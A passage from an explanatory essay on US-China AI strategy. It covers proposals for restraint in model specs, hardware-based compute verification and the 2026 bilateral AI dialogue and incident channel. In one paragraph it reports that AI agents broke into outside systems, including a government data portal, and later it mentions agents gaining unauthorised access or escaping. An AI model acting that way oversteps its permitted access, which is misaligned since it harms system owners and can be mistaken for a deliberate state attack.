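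Patell and Guest suggest several measures that would not need a major technical breakthrough. Besides diplomacy, they consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. They also consider changing who works with powerful AI inside the government, how officials may use it, and who has the power to start a war. A company could rewrite a model spec within weeks, but China would have trouble checking that the American military's copy of the model followed it. China could more easily see a change to the law on war powers, but that change would probably take longer than six months, and Congress could reverse it.

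Some Americans may object that this amounts to making a concession to an adversary and getting nothing in return. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit, since a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won. They also point to times in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a nuclear war. But a promise of restraint could backfire. Telling China that the United States won't use its AI to destroy China implies that the United States might soon be able to, which Chinese leaders may not have believed before.

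American officials have tried to reassure China about their aims. In early December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or seeking regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. About two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips it rents abroad. A Chinese official could believe Colby's account of present policy and still worry about what a much stronger America would want.

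### Guarantees built into hardware

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample an adversary. These would avoid the problem of changing intentions, because a later president couldn't simply decide to break them. Their more speculative ideas include escrow mechanisms and automatic degradation, though they warn that some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also discuss hardware mechanisms that would keep AIs from having certain capabilities.

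AI chips could be made to keep a record of their work that their owners can't alter. Inspectors could add up the records from all of a country's chips and compare the total with the training runs its companies had declared. If the declared runs left a fifth of the computing time unexplained, inspectors would know to look for an undeclared project. A stronger safeguard might prevent chips from joining a training run above an agreed size. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes something more limited, a firmware update that would let chips report their location. The update is meant to catch smugglers, but it could also help rivals check where each other's computing power is.

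These mechanisms couldn't be ready in time if work on them began only when a six-month lead appeared. Suppose every chip made from today on contained one, and the world's total compute doubled every year. The new chips would provide only about 29 per cent of that compute after six months, and half after a year. A firmware update could cover some of the older chips sooner, but the rival would have to trust that the update did what the other side claimed.

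A limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a fixed limit allows a training run that is effectively twice as large a year later. The limit also could not control what a general does with an existing model.

Hardware guarantees would backfire worst if they created a new target. If an agreement let inspectors switch off chips remotely, a hacker who got control of the switch could shut down much of a country's AI at once. Each side might then want to use the switch before the other did, and this kind of first-strike advantage makes peaceful deals hard to keep. China would have another reason to be suspicious, because American companies design many of the best chips. A mechanism that only records what a chip has done avoids most of this danger but does less to stop a country from breaking the agreement.

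### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments began a new dialogue in September 2026, which has so far focused more on accidents than on power shifts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Chips strongly affect how far and how fast the balance in AI shifts, so a dialogue that excludes them can do little about either.

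Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the New York talks, which China's commerce ministry counts as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly the same. The White House, however, calls the technology "super intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November", while China expected it "in November".

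Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Such a dialogue is useful for preventing wars that start by mistake, but it does not solve the commitment problem because it gives the stronger side no reason to keep its promises.

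A government could mistake an AI agent's actions for a deliberate attack even if nobody had ordered one. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into several outside systems, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if something similar happened to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. An incident channel would give the two governments a way to try to reassure each other.

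The US and Chinese governments have not publicly agreed on what counts as an AI incident or who would answer a call about one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects several suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger for a call. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

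Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such details in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* described three possible topics: how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. It also raised the question of what should happen to a government that failed to report. Without agreed consequences, either side could stay silent whenever an incident would reveal a secret project.

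Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both armies kept to this, a "flash war" between automated forces would be less likely. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether an officer could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

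The follow-up AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to have been no public report of it by early December, though it may have been held quietly or postponed. Either way, the two governments had not announced a working incident channel. Their armed forces had continued to talk through older arrangements. Defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communication, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

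A channel for rival states to report AI incidents to each other could help during a six-month lead, because it would need only trained staff and agreed procedures, which governments can set up much faster than they can change the balance of AI capability. But a state that had sabotaged a rival's training run could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and the rival might believe the lie if earlier reports had been honest. Even an honest report might reveal what the newest models can do by explaining how an agent escaped.

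Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest agreements the United States and China made in September may already be close to the most they can manage. He thinks cooperation is difficult partly because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief also gives China a reason to wait instead of attacking. A larger American lead could therefore make China more willing to negotiate limits, but also more afraid of what would happen if the talks failed.
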